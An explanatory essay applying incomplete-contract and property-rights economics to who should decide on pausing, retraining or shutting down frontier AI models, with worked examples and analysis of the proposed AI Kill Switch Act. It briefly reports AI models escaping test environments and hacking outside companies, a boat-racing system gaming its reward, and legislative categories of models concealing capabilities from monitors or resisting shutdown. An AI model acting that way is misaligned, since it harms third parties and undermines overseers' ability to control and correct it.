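# Who should hold the power to pause, retrain or shut down a frontier AI model

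## What are residual control rights, and why do pause and shutdown decisions fall under them?

Residual control rights are the rights to decide whatever contracts and laws leave open about the use of an asset. The idea comes from the economics of ownership, in which owning an asset means holding these rights over it. The asset here is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It exists as a set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has the weights and enough computers can run it. Decisions to pause, retrain or shut down such a model are stop decisions. No contract or statute settles in advance every case in which someone ought to stop a model, so much depends on who holds the residual control rights and can decide the remaining cases. The main candidates are a government, the board of the company that built the model, and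 an independent trust.

### Why contracts and laws have gaps

A baker rents the ground floor of a building under a lease that fixes the rent, the opening hours and who repairs the boiler. During the lease, a telephone company offers money to fix an antenna to the wall above the shop window. The lease has no clause about antennas, so the building's owner decides whether to accept, unless custom or statute gives that decision to someone else. Hart (1989), in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, stated the general rule that an owner may use an asset in any way that does not conflict with a prior contract, custom or law.

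Economists call the lease an incomplete contract because it doesn't cover every situation that may arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the usual explanations for such gaps, and the lease illustrates most of them. Nobody at the signing thought of antennas. The owner and the baker could have paid lawyers to cover every object someone might attach to a wall, but the fees would have exceeded the cost of any likely dispute. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or have a judge fill in the missing term once they know more.

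A contract term is also hard to enforce if neither party can prove whether it was broken. Suppose the owner and the baker can both see that the baker treats the old wooden floor roughly. A clause requiring "careful use" helps little if a judge, two years later, cannot tell rough treatment from age. A fact is verifiable only if a party can prove it to a court, so facts that both parties have observed may still be unverifiable. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, gave the example of a manager's effort in setting up a well-run firm. A business partner may observe that effort but be unable to prove it to a court, so a contract that made payment depend on it would be hard to enforce.

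Legislators face the same limits. They cannot foresee everything, they have little time to draft, and a statute is weak if it depends on facts that no court can establish.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalled that he and Sanford Grossman were studying the difference between a firm and a contract in 1983 when they realized they had been assuming complete contracts. Once they dropped that assumption, the important question became "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" *Popular information* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016), written for the Nobel Prize website, explains that when a contract cannot specify what the parties should do, it has to specify who decides when they disagree.

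### Specific rights, residual rights and the right to profits

The baker's right to occupy the ground floor for ten years is a specific right because the lease names it. The owner cannot take it back in year four for a better tenant, but keeps every right the lease does not name. Grossman and Hart illustrated the same division with a printer and a publisher. The publisher has a contract for a fixed number of copies, but the book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract does not cover. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. They added that ownership is never absolute, since a firm may need its lender's permission to sell a machine that secures a loan, and a government can take rights away by force.

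Hart pointed out that control rights and profit rights often go together but don't have to. If the owner's sister put up half the money for the building, she might receive half the rent and have no say over antennas. An investor can get a share of a firm's profits by contract, but needs control of the firm's assets to decide what happens to them.

Large companies separate votes from rights to cash flows by issuing different classes of share. At SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, Elon Musk holds about 42% of the rights to cash flows and more than 80% of the votes (Adams and Ferreira, 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*). The paper also found that about 35% of US companies going public in 2025 had unequal voting rights, up from roughly 10% in 2000.

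Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has taken the separation of control from profits further. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits, held by a company that the seven co-founders set up. A trust holds another class of stock, also without profits, whose votes elect a majority of the board. Strategic business partners hold most of a third class, which has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November 2026 that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. Buyers paid about $93.5 billion in total without gaining a majority of the general vote.

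### What pausing, retraining and shutting down involve

The stop decisions differ in how far people can take them back, and the treatment of the weights makes the largest difference.

| Decision | What people do | Can they undo it? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halt the model's training, release or use for a time, intending to decide later whether to resume | Yes, though not the lost time | Idle computers, lost sales, interrupted customers |
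| Retraining | Train the model further to change its behaviour, which produces new weights | Yes, if the developer keeps the old weights | Computing, staff time and fresh tests, with a risk that the fault survives or a new one appears |
| Shutdown, weights kept | End all running of the model and store the weights | Yes, by loading the weights again | Lost service with no date for its return, and the need to guard the stored weights |
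| Shutdown, weights deleted | End all running and erase every copy | No; a new training run would produce a different model | The whole investment in training, and evidence about what went wrong |

A pause can range from withdrawing one model from sale to stopping development across an industry. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). On the first day, a pause looks the same to a customer as a shutdown in which the weights are kept. But after a pause someone still has to decide whether to resume, while after a shutdown the model stays off unless somebody reopens the question.

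Pausing or shutting down a model puts large sums at stake. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, and more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Stopping a single model would cost less than $185 million a day, since many customers could move to another one. But Anthropic would still have to pay for computing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

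Retraining changes the model's weights, so the developer has to test the model again. Changing the filters around a model, such as a separate program that blocks certain requests, leaves the weights as they were, and anyone who accesses the model without the filters gets the old behaviour.

Deletion is the only step in the table that nobody can reverse. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown but would require the company to preserve the weights and operating records. The office of Congressman Lieu, the bill's sponsor, says this is so that people can learn from failures. The bill applies only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, so a company that erased one would lose at least that much. Deletion also works only if it reaches every copy, so it does little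 if someone has already stolen the weights.

The same bill lists milder measures: slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It also directs the Secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, which would harm people who have no contract with the developer.

### Why so many stop decisions are residual

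Some reasons for stopping a model are easy to foresee, so a rule can list them in advance. The bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives received on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, lists several kinds of incident that would trigger the Secretary's power. One is unintended model conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Another is a model's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down. A court can check whether the first kind has occurred by counting deaths and estimating damage.

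Even here, the rule specifies only when the Secretary can act. Once an incident has occurred, the Secretary "may" order action proportionate to its nature and immediacy, from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The drafters left that choice to the Secretary instead of prescribing a response to each incident.

Other stops are not on the list at all, and the way developers train models makes such omissions likely. Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for some outputs and not others, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared the reward to an incomplete contract. In their example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets without ever finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, noting that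 a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible pair of input and output, and there are too many to list. People who cannot specify all the behaviour they want from a model are unlikely to be able to list, in a law or contract, all the behaviour for which they would want to stop it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reported that the bill's sponsors cited the episode in support of their proposal. Yet the bill may not cover it, because the models were undergoing an internal evaluation and the bill counts only occurrences "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The text does not settle whether an intrusion into another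 company's live systems is still part of a test, so the developer's lawyer could argue that the episode is exempt.

Even when everyone agrees on the kind of danger to guard against, engineers may be alarmed by a model's behaviour but unable to prove to an outsider that it will lead to harm. When the US government restricted access to an Anthropic model in June 2026, officials believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards, while the company maintained that the problem was limited.

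Time is often short as well. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force throughout, and a court could review it only afterwards. The drafters evidently expected that someone would have to act before the facts were settled.

### The parties around a model

Executives make the everyday decisions to train, release and withdraw models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an internal group at OpenAI assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The board delegates this power to executives and can take it back or dismiss them.

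The board of directors has the general right to run the company, and therefore to decide what happens to the weights the company owns. In Grossman and Hart's account of a corporation, the shareholders as a group have control and delegate it to the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue a stated public mission alongside the financial interests of stockholders, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Directors who gave up revenue to stop a dangerous model could cite that mission. It is less clear whether executives must bring release decisions to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that executives defer to the board on a release. If there is none, the documents also leave open who has the power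 to release a model.

Shareholders are normally entitled to the profits and a vote on directors, but they have no right to order a particular model switched off. At Anthropic, the founders' share dominates the general vote, which fills three of the seven board seats.

A trust or foundation can sit above the board. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint and remove the other four directors, so they influence a model mainly by choosing the people who can stop it. Mowshowitz reads the share-offering documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the business but appoints every director. Its safety committee also holds a nearly pure residual right because, according to Stokel-Walker, it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own written safety thresholds.

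The cloud host owns the data centres where a developer trains or runs its models. The developer controls the weights, and the host controls the machines, subject to its promises in the service contract. The host could interrupt a model by withdrawing its machines, even with no right to the model itself, though the developer could move the weights elsewhere if it found the capacity.

A government's rights usually take the form of specific statutory powers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists tools US officials might use, including export controls, security classification, procurement and priority orders of the kind the Defense Production Act allows. It finds no clear answer to who may release, delay, restrict or modify a frontier model. Unlike the other parties, a government can also change the law to transfer decisions from the owner to itself.

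Three of these parties are serious candidates to be the holder, the body entitled to make the stop decision when no rule settles it. Government officials can bind every company in their jurisdiction and do not depend on any one company's sales. A company's board already has the legal right to decide in most cases, and it can demand information from the people who built the model. An independent trust would give the decision, or the power to choose who makes it, to people with no financial stake in the outcome. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an existing trust of this kind, designed to insulate its five trustees from any financial interest in the company.

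## What does property-rights theory say about who should hold the decision?

The property-rights theory of the firm, which grew out of the idea of residual control rights, explains who should own an asset by looking at what people do before anything unforeseen happens. People put less work into a joint project if they expect someone else to take the proceeds, and whoever holds the residual rights is well placed to take them. With a frontier model, much of the important work is searching for dangerous behaviour, and the company that built the model is usually best able to do it. Who holds the decision therefore affects how hard that company looks, as well as what happens once it finds something.

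### Investment, surprise and renegotiation

Grossman and Hart model two firms whose managers depend on each other. In their example, a power station stands next to a coal mine and burns the mine's coal.

1. The managers sign a contract. Coal can contain too many kinds of impurity to deal with one by one, so the contract settles only who owns the station and who owns the mine.
2. Each manager invests in the relationship, for instance by spending months organising the plant around this particular coal. A court could not measure that effort, so the contract cannot require it.
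3. The surprise arrives: the coal is high in ash. If the station owns the mine, its manager can send the miners to a cleaner deposit. If the mine owns the station, its manager can have the boiler adapted to the dirtier coal.
4. The managers renegotiate, which means that they bargain over a new deal now that they know the facts.

In the model, bargaining costs nothing and both managers have the same information, so they always end up doing whatever is best for the two firms together. This happens whoever owns the mine. Ownership changes how they divide the gain, because an owner can refuse a deal and use the asset as he or she likes. Grossman and Hart assumed that the managers split the gain from a deal equally:

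*manager's payoff = payoff without a deal + ½ × joint gain from the deal*

Suppose the station's manager could make an investment worth 10 to the station if the two sides reach a deal and nothing if they don't. The investment raises the joint gain by 10, and the manager keeps 5. If it costs 6, the manager won't make it, although the two firms together would have been 4 better off. In general, a manager puts half the weight on an investment's value with a deal and half on its value without one. Grossman and Hart noted that this weighting distorts investment even though the outcome without a deal never occurs.

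Owning the right asset makes an investment worth more if talks fail, so the owner invests more, while the manager who has given up the asset invests less. This is why, in property-rights theory, buying a supplier can do harm as well as good.

Grossman and Hart argued that nobody could enforce an owner's promise to avoid the harm by interfering only when it helps, since residual rights are the powers that the parties could not specify in advance. A government with a general power to stop models would have the same difficulty. If it promised to stop only dangerous ones, a lab could not enforce that promise in court unless someone had first defined "dangerous".

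The choice is easy in two cases. If a decision hardly affects one of the firms, the other should control it, because the indifferent firm will invest just as much either way. If each firm cares mainly about how its own assets are used, the firms should stay separate. Stopping a frontier model fits neither case. The lab may lose a lot of revenue and the public may escape a large harm, so someone with a lot at stake will lack control, whoever holds the decision.

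### Control as the power to exclude

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduced ownership to a single right, that of keeping other people from using an asset. This right is close to the power to stop a model, since whoever can keep everyone away from the model's weights can stop it.

Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who is the customer. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is useful only on this yacht and only the tycoon will pay for. The tycoon values the result at 240, so the chef ought to learn it. The three cannot sign a long-term contract, so they will bargain after the chef has learned the cuisine.

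If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs agreement from both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split of 240 gives the chef 80, which is less than the 100 that training costs, so the chef doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because any competent skipper will do. The chef then receives half of the 240, or 120, and trains. The chef would also train if the chef owned the yacht.

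Hart and Moore then let the skipper invest too, spending 100 to add a further 240 to the value of the cruise. If either the chef or the skipper owns the yacht, the other doesn't invest. Both invest if the tycoon owns it, so the best owner in this case is someone who invests nothing but whose agreement everyone needs. The fact that a lab's engineers do the safety work is therefore not enough to show that the lab should hold the stop decision.

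The tycoon still has to pay the chef, though, because there is no dinner unless the chef cooks it. But a government that already knows a model is dangerous may need nothing more from the lab to switch the model off. Much of the example below depends on this difference.

Hart and Moore also showed that assets that are useless apart should have one owner. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, each could block the other. Giving both to the chef would make the chef and the tycoon more willing to invest, without making the skipper less willing. Weights and the computers that run them are a similar pair. But this argument is about the incentive to make a model valuable. Separate ownership doesn't make a model harder to stop, since either owner can stop it alone.

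Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objected that the Hart-Moore model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The objection matters here because the models represent a government, a board or a trust as one person, although each consists of people with their own reasons to act or not.

### A worked example of a stop decision

Suppose, with illustrative numbers in arbitrary units of money, that one training run in 10 produces a dangerous model. Running a dangerous model brings the lab 20 in revenue and causes 100 of harm. The lab bears 10 of the harm, say through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public bears the other 90. The lab therefore gains 10 by running the model, while the lab and the public together lose 80.

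Before anyone decides, the lab can make an extra effort to test the model. This costs the lab 1 per run and raises the chance of detecting a danger from 0.3 to 0.9. No court can verify whether the lab made the effort, but the lab and the government both see what the tests detect. The government bargains on the public's behalf. The example assumes that a detected danger is certain to be real and that nobody stops a model in which the tests found nothing, so it leaves aside how much evidence a holder should want before stopping a model.

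The ideal would be to stop every dangerous run without spending anything on effort. Measured against that ideal, the average loss per run depends on the effort and on whether the holder acts:

- If the lab makes the effort and the holder stops every danger detected, one dangerous model in ten still gets through. The loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 80 = 0.8, plus 1 for the effort, which makes 1.8.
- If the lab makes no effort and the holder stops every danger detected, seven dangerous models in ten get through. The loss is 0.1 × 0.7 × 80 = 5.6.
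- If nobody ever stops a model, the loss is 0.1 × 80 = 8.

Suppose first that the lab holds the decision, tests have found a danger, and there is time to bargain. Without a deal, the lab runs the model and gains 10. A deal to stop leaves the two sides better off by 80 in total. If they split that equally, the government pays the lab 50 to stop, which is the 10 the lab gives up plus half of the 80. The lab gets better terms because it controls something the public needs, which economists call hold-up.

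The hold-up also gives the lab a reason to look for dangers. The lab gets 50 if it detects a danger and 10 if it misses one, a difference of 40. Extra effort yields 0.1 × 0.6 × 40 = 2.4 on average and costs 1, so the lab makes the effort. The loss is 1.8.

Suppose instead that the government holds the decision and has no duty to compensate the lab. When the tests find a danger, the government stops the model and the lab gets nothing. If the tests had missed the danger, the lab would have made 10. Effort costs the lab 1 and makes it more likely to lose that 10, so the lab makes no effort and the loss is 5.6. The loss would be the same if an independent trust with no money to pay the lab held the decision.

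If there is no time to bargain, the order reverses, and government control gives the smaller loss. A lab that holds the decision runs the dangerous model, because it gains 10 by running it and nothing by stopping. It also has no reason to test harder, so the loss is 8. The government can stop the model without negotiating, so the loss under its control remains 5.6.

Compensation can restore the lab's effort under government control. If the government pays the lab an amount *c* for each stop, detecting a danger is worth *c* − 10 to the lab. The lab gains from making the effort when 0.1 × 0.6 × (*c* − 10) is more than 1, so *c* must be above about 27.

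| Holder of the decision | Time to bargain | Does the lab make the effort? | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Yes | Yes | 1.8 |
| Lab | No | No | 8 |
| Government, no compensation | Yes or no | No | 5.6 |
| Government, paying more than about 27 per stop | Yes or no | Yes | 1.8 |

The payments are not losses, because the lab receives what the government pays, but they do affect what the lab wants to build. Suppose a safe model also earns the lab 20. With compensation of 27 and full effort, a dangerous model earns it 0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × 10 = 25.3 on average. The lab would earn more from a dangerous model than a safe one, and might take fewer precautions in training. If the lab holds the decision and bargains for 50 each time, a dangerous model earns it 46. For compensation to encourage effort without making dangerous models more profitable than safe ones, a safe model would have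 to earn the lab more than 25.

Lab control is also less efficient than the table shows if testing is expensive. The extra effort is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 80 = 4.8 to the two sides together but only 2.4 to the lab, so the lab would not make the effort if it cost 3. This is the same underinvestment as at the power station, where the manager refused to spend 6 to create 10.

### Approval, valuation and signals

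Later papers applied the theory to governments and to parties with conflicting aims. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked who has to approve changes to how a service such as a prison is run. If the government owns the prison, the manager needs its approval for every change, whether it cuts costs or improves quality. A private contractor who controls the prison can cut costs without approval unless the contract forbids it, but has to negotiate with the government to get paid for an improvement.

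A private lab is in much the same position as the contractor. It can shorten its tests without asking anyone, unless a law or contract restricts this. If it wants payment for stopping a profitable model, it has to find someone willing to pay. The manager of a government-owned lab would need approval to shorten the tests or to stop the model.

In *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001), Besley and Ghatak studied projects whose benefits reach everyone involved, whoever is in charge. They found that control should go to the party that values the project most, even if another party makes the investment. This result seems to favour the public's side.

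In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the children but can't do the work itself. If the government owns the school, it will keep any improvement going because it values the improvement itself. The charity would get its 5 anyway, so it has no reason to contribute, and the government won't spend 2 to get 1. If the charity owns the school, it still needs the government's help to finish the job. They split the total value of 6 equally, so the government gets 3 for its 2 and makes the improvement.

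In the stop example the public bears nine times as much harm as the lab, so Besley and Ghatak's rule would seem to favour control by the government, or by a trust acting for the public. But uncompensated government control does badly in the example, because the government can do without the lab once the tests have found a danger, whereas the charity in Besley and Ghatak's model could not do without the government.

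The lab's bargaining power therefore depends on the kind of stop. A government that wants to shut a model down may need little from the lab beyond obedience. To retrain the model, the government needs the engineers who know it, and has to offer them something. The lab can then expect a share of the benefit, which gives it some reason to look for faults that retraining could fix.

Besley and Ghatak also considered parties that both value a project but want it designed differently, such as a religious and a secular body running a school. If they differ enough, giving control to the party that values the project more may no longer be best. A lab and a government can differ even more, because the lab in the example makes money by running the dangerous model. Besley and Ghatak also cautioned that a government may undervalue a public good, and that an overzealous private body may provide too much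 of it, which here would mean stopping safe models.

Control can pass from one party to another. With a business loan, the borrower runs the firm while making repayments, and the lender can take over after a default. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, analysed a contract between an entrepreneur with no wealth and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about non-monetary returns from the project. Where no contract can align their aims, the two may do best to let control depend on a signal of how the project is going.

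Yerramilli (2011) similarly found, in a different model, that either the investor should have control throughout or the manager should keep it only if interim performance is good. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result holds only under an additional condition, so contingent control does not always resolve conflicting aims.

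For a frontier model, the lab could keep the decision while its tests find no danger and lose it to the government when they find one. In the worked example, the loss is still 5.6 under this arrangement, because the lab makes no extra effort when the results of its own tests could take the decision away from it.

The result changes if someone other than the lab provides the signal. If the government hires an outside tester who can find as much as the lab could, the cost is still 1. Each danger detected saves the public 90, so the tester's effort is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 90 = 5.4 to the government, which pays for it. The loss falls to 1.8 without any payment to the lab. However, it is hard to find a tester who knows the model as well as the people who trained it.

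### Could a clever contract make ownership irrelevant?

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) challenged the theory's foundations. The managers in these models cannot describe future events, yet they can work out what their investments are likely to be worth to them. Maskin and Tirole argued that people who can do this can also write a contract that lists the possible payoffs, agree now on which payoffs they want in each case, and fill in the physical details later.

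A contract between the power station and the mine would then list numbered options without mentioning ash. It would give each option's payoff for the station and for the mine, and specify which option to choose from any given list. After the surprise, the managers would identify the real action behind each number. Each might gain by lying about this, so the contract would also need a procedure, a game of proposals and claims, in which honesty is the best strategy. The procedure could include a rule such as "do what the station proposes", but not "use the cleaner coal", because the managers did not know beforehand that the coal's cleanliness would matter.

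Where such contracts work, the parties lose nothing by being unable to describe the future, and ownership has no special role. In the stop example, a simple version would be for the government and the lab to agree in advance that the government may stop any model for a payment of 27, without saying what counts as dangerous. The lab would make the effort, the government would pay to stop the model whenever the tests found a danger, and the loss would be 1.8 whether the lab or the government owned the weights.

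*Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) had already shown that a contract can usually secure efficient investment if it fixes what happens when renegotiation fails and gives one side all the bargaining power. In the stop example, a lab with all the bargaining power could charge 90 for a stop. Detecting a danger would then be worth 80 to the lab, exactly what the stop saves the two sides together. The lab would therefore make every effort worth making to detect dangers, but it would also have an even stronger reason to produce dangerous models.

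Maskin and Tirole's theorem requires that both parties learn the facts after the event and can attach probabilities to their possible payoffs beforehand. They must also be able to commit not to renegotiate, or else be at least slightly risk-averse. Maskin acknowledged in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that being unable to describe events can matter when these conditions fail. He and Tirole objected that economists had assumed people were too rational to be troubled by transaction costs, and had then used those costs to explain ownership. They did not deny that such costs matter in reality.

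Hart and Moore responded in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Maskin and Tirole counted it among a handful of papers in which the best possible contract, derived from first principles, is no contract at all. These papers justify the theory in particular settings, but Maskin and Tirole's point was that most of the literature had not attempted such a derivation.

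Nine years later, in *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) conceded that the earlier approach had foundational weaknesses and dropped the assumption that people always bargain to an efficient result. In their new model, a court can enforce the letter of a deal but not its spirit. For example, a judge can tell whether a wedding caterer delivered food, but not whether the cake was as good as it should have been.

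In Hart and Moore's theory, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. A party that gets less feels cheated and holds back effort that no court can enforce, which Hart and Moore call shading. A contract that leaves many outcomes open can adapt to events better than a rigid one, but it gives both sides more to feel cheated about.

In the stop example, the two sides could settle on any price between 10, the least the lab would accept, and 90, the most the government would pay. At a price of 50, each side gets 40 less than its best outcome. If each retaliates by imposing a loss on the other equal to a quarter of that shortfall, shading destroys 20 of the 80 that stopping saves. For example, the lab might switch the model off as agreed but not mention what its engineers suspect about the next one. Fixing the price in advance would give both sides less to resent.

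Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) tested the idea in *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence*. Flexible contracts led to significant shading and rigid contracts to much less, although under standard assumptions the flexible ones should have done better. This result supports the 2008 model's account of how people behave. It is weaker evidence about how a government and an AI company would behave, because their officials and executives might shade for reasons that no experiment on contracts includes.

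### Which assumptions fail for frontier AI

Property-rights theory relies on calm renegotiation, and a dangerous model may not allow time for it. The drafters of the AI Kill Switch Act expected to need orders that take effect before any appeal. In the worked example, if *t* is the chance that the two sides have time to talk, a lab that makes the effort produces an average loss of 1 + 0.1 × 80 × (1 − 0.9*t*), or 9 − 7.2*t*. This is below the 5.6 average loss under uncompensated government control only when *t* is more than about 0.47. When *t* is lower than that, the government is the better holder even though the lab stops looking.

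Bargaining can also go badly when there is plenty of time. Kovvali and Macey (2025), in *Private Profits and Public Business*, describe the standard example of hold-up, in which General Motors designed its cars around parts from a supplier, Fisher Body. Switching suppliers was then hard, so Fisher Body could demand better terms. General Motors eventually bought Fisher Body.

Kovvali and Macey argued that a government is exposed in the same way when it depends on one essential firm, as it often does in defence and electricity. Once a project is under way, the government's threats lose force because it cannot let the firm fail. They did not discuss AI, but their argument also applies if public services come to depend on one lab's model. The government might then have every right to stop the model but still have to negotiate with the lab.

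The property-rights models also assume that both sides see the same facts, but a lab usually knows far more about its AI model than any official does. If only the lab can see what its tests detect, the loss under uncompensated government control rises from 5.6 to 8, because the lab would lose 10 by reporting a danger and so keeps quiet.

Compensation doesn't solve this. If a safe model earns the lab 20 and each stop pays 27, the lab earns more by stopping a safe model than by running it. If nobody could check its reports, the lab would report a danger every time. A payment below 20 would discourage false alarms but would be too small to make the extra testing worthwhile. Even when both sides have some of the evidence, they may interpret it differently, as officials and Anthropic did in June 2026.

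The last assumption, made by Hart and Moore in 2008 and by Hart and colleagues in their work on prisons, is that nobody runs out of money. With enough money on both sides, the public could pay a lab to stop, or a court could make the lab pay for the harm it caused. If the lab in the worked example had to pay for all 100 of the harm, it would lose 80 by running a dangerous model, so it would test thoroughly and choose to stop the model.

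A lab would not need to have the full 100 at stake for this. Once it has more than 20 to lose, it will stop any danger it detects. Once it has more than about 37 to lose, the extra effort is worth its cost of 1, since 0.1 × 0.6 × (37 − 20) is just over 1.

But a company cannot lose more than it owns, and the harm from a frontier model might be far greater than that. Suppose the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, and the lab still had only 37 to lose. Raising the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.9 would be worth about 599 per run to everyone combined, but the lab would spend no more than about 1 on it.

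## Can the grounds for stopping a model be written down in advance?

If legislators or contract drafters could list every ground for stopping a model, a court could enforce the list, and it would matter much less who held the residual right. Members of Congress have tried to write such grounds into two bills, and Anthropic and OpenAI have written them into their safety policies. OpenAI and Microsoft once made large sums depend on the arrival of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

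### Which companies and models the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses mostly financial tests to determine which companies it covers. A company is covered if it offers third parties a system that passes the $100 million computing test, based on U.S. cloud prices, and if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

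Lawyers could apply these tests system by system or company by company, and the choice greatly affects which models are covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties. On that reading, a model a lab keeps for its own staff falls outside the bill, however capable it is. A newly released model would fall outside too, because it earned nothing in the previous year.

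But the bill defines "covered technology" by computing cost alone, and puts the customer and revenue tests in the definition of the company. A government lawyer could therefore argue that a company that qualifies through one product is responsible for all its expensive models, including unreleased ones.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle the point, because the bill lets the Secretary update both definitions by rule every year, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA would also determine which incidents count, but the bill gives the agency no power to change the list of incidents.

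### The four kinds of incident

The Secretary can order a stop only after one of four kinds of "covered incident". Besides interference with a shutdown instruction and unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, the bill lists:

- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

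Only the entry on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. A court would struggle to establish a model's "intention" or "goal". Taken literally, the loss-of-control entry would cover even the boat-racing system, if it had cost enough to train. Developers often find their models doing small things that nobody intended. A Secretary could usually cite such an incident to justify acting, or could avoid acting by saying that the goal was intended.

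Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the weights, warn users and confirm that it has complied, and officials then check its compliance by audit or inspection. If the company petitions for reconsideration and the Secretary does not answer in time, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

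A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a large lab might find paying cheaper than complying for a time. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue.

The bill treats milder measures inconsistently. It directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to build controls that can slow, restrict or suspend a system when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. But the Secretary can order companies to use those controls only after determining that an incident "has occurred".

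At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats had just elected Lieu caucus chair, which will give him a say over the agenda when they take control of the House in January.

The Senate has already stopped a similar proposal. In September the Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance a separate AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026), but Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). A bill that passed both chambers would still need President Trump's signature, and he had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans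 lost the midterm elections. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggested that Trump might reconsider on AI, one of the few areas with support in both parties.

### Does an escaped test still count as a test?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an autonomous agent without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI took responsibility five days later. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype, and that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation. Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology firm. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment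 connected to the internet.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the June dispute over Anthropic's models. The bill's testing exemption covers red-teaming, which it defines as structured testing that uses adversarial methods to find flaws, in a controlled environment and under simulated real-world conditions. Hugging Face's live systems were neither a simulation nor under OpenAI's control, so the agent's conduct there was not red-teaming.

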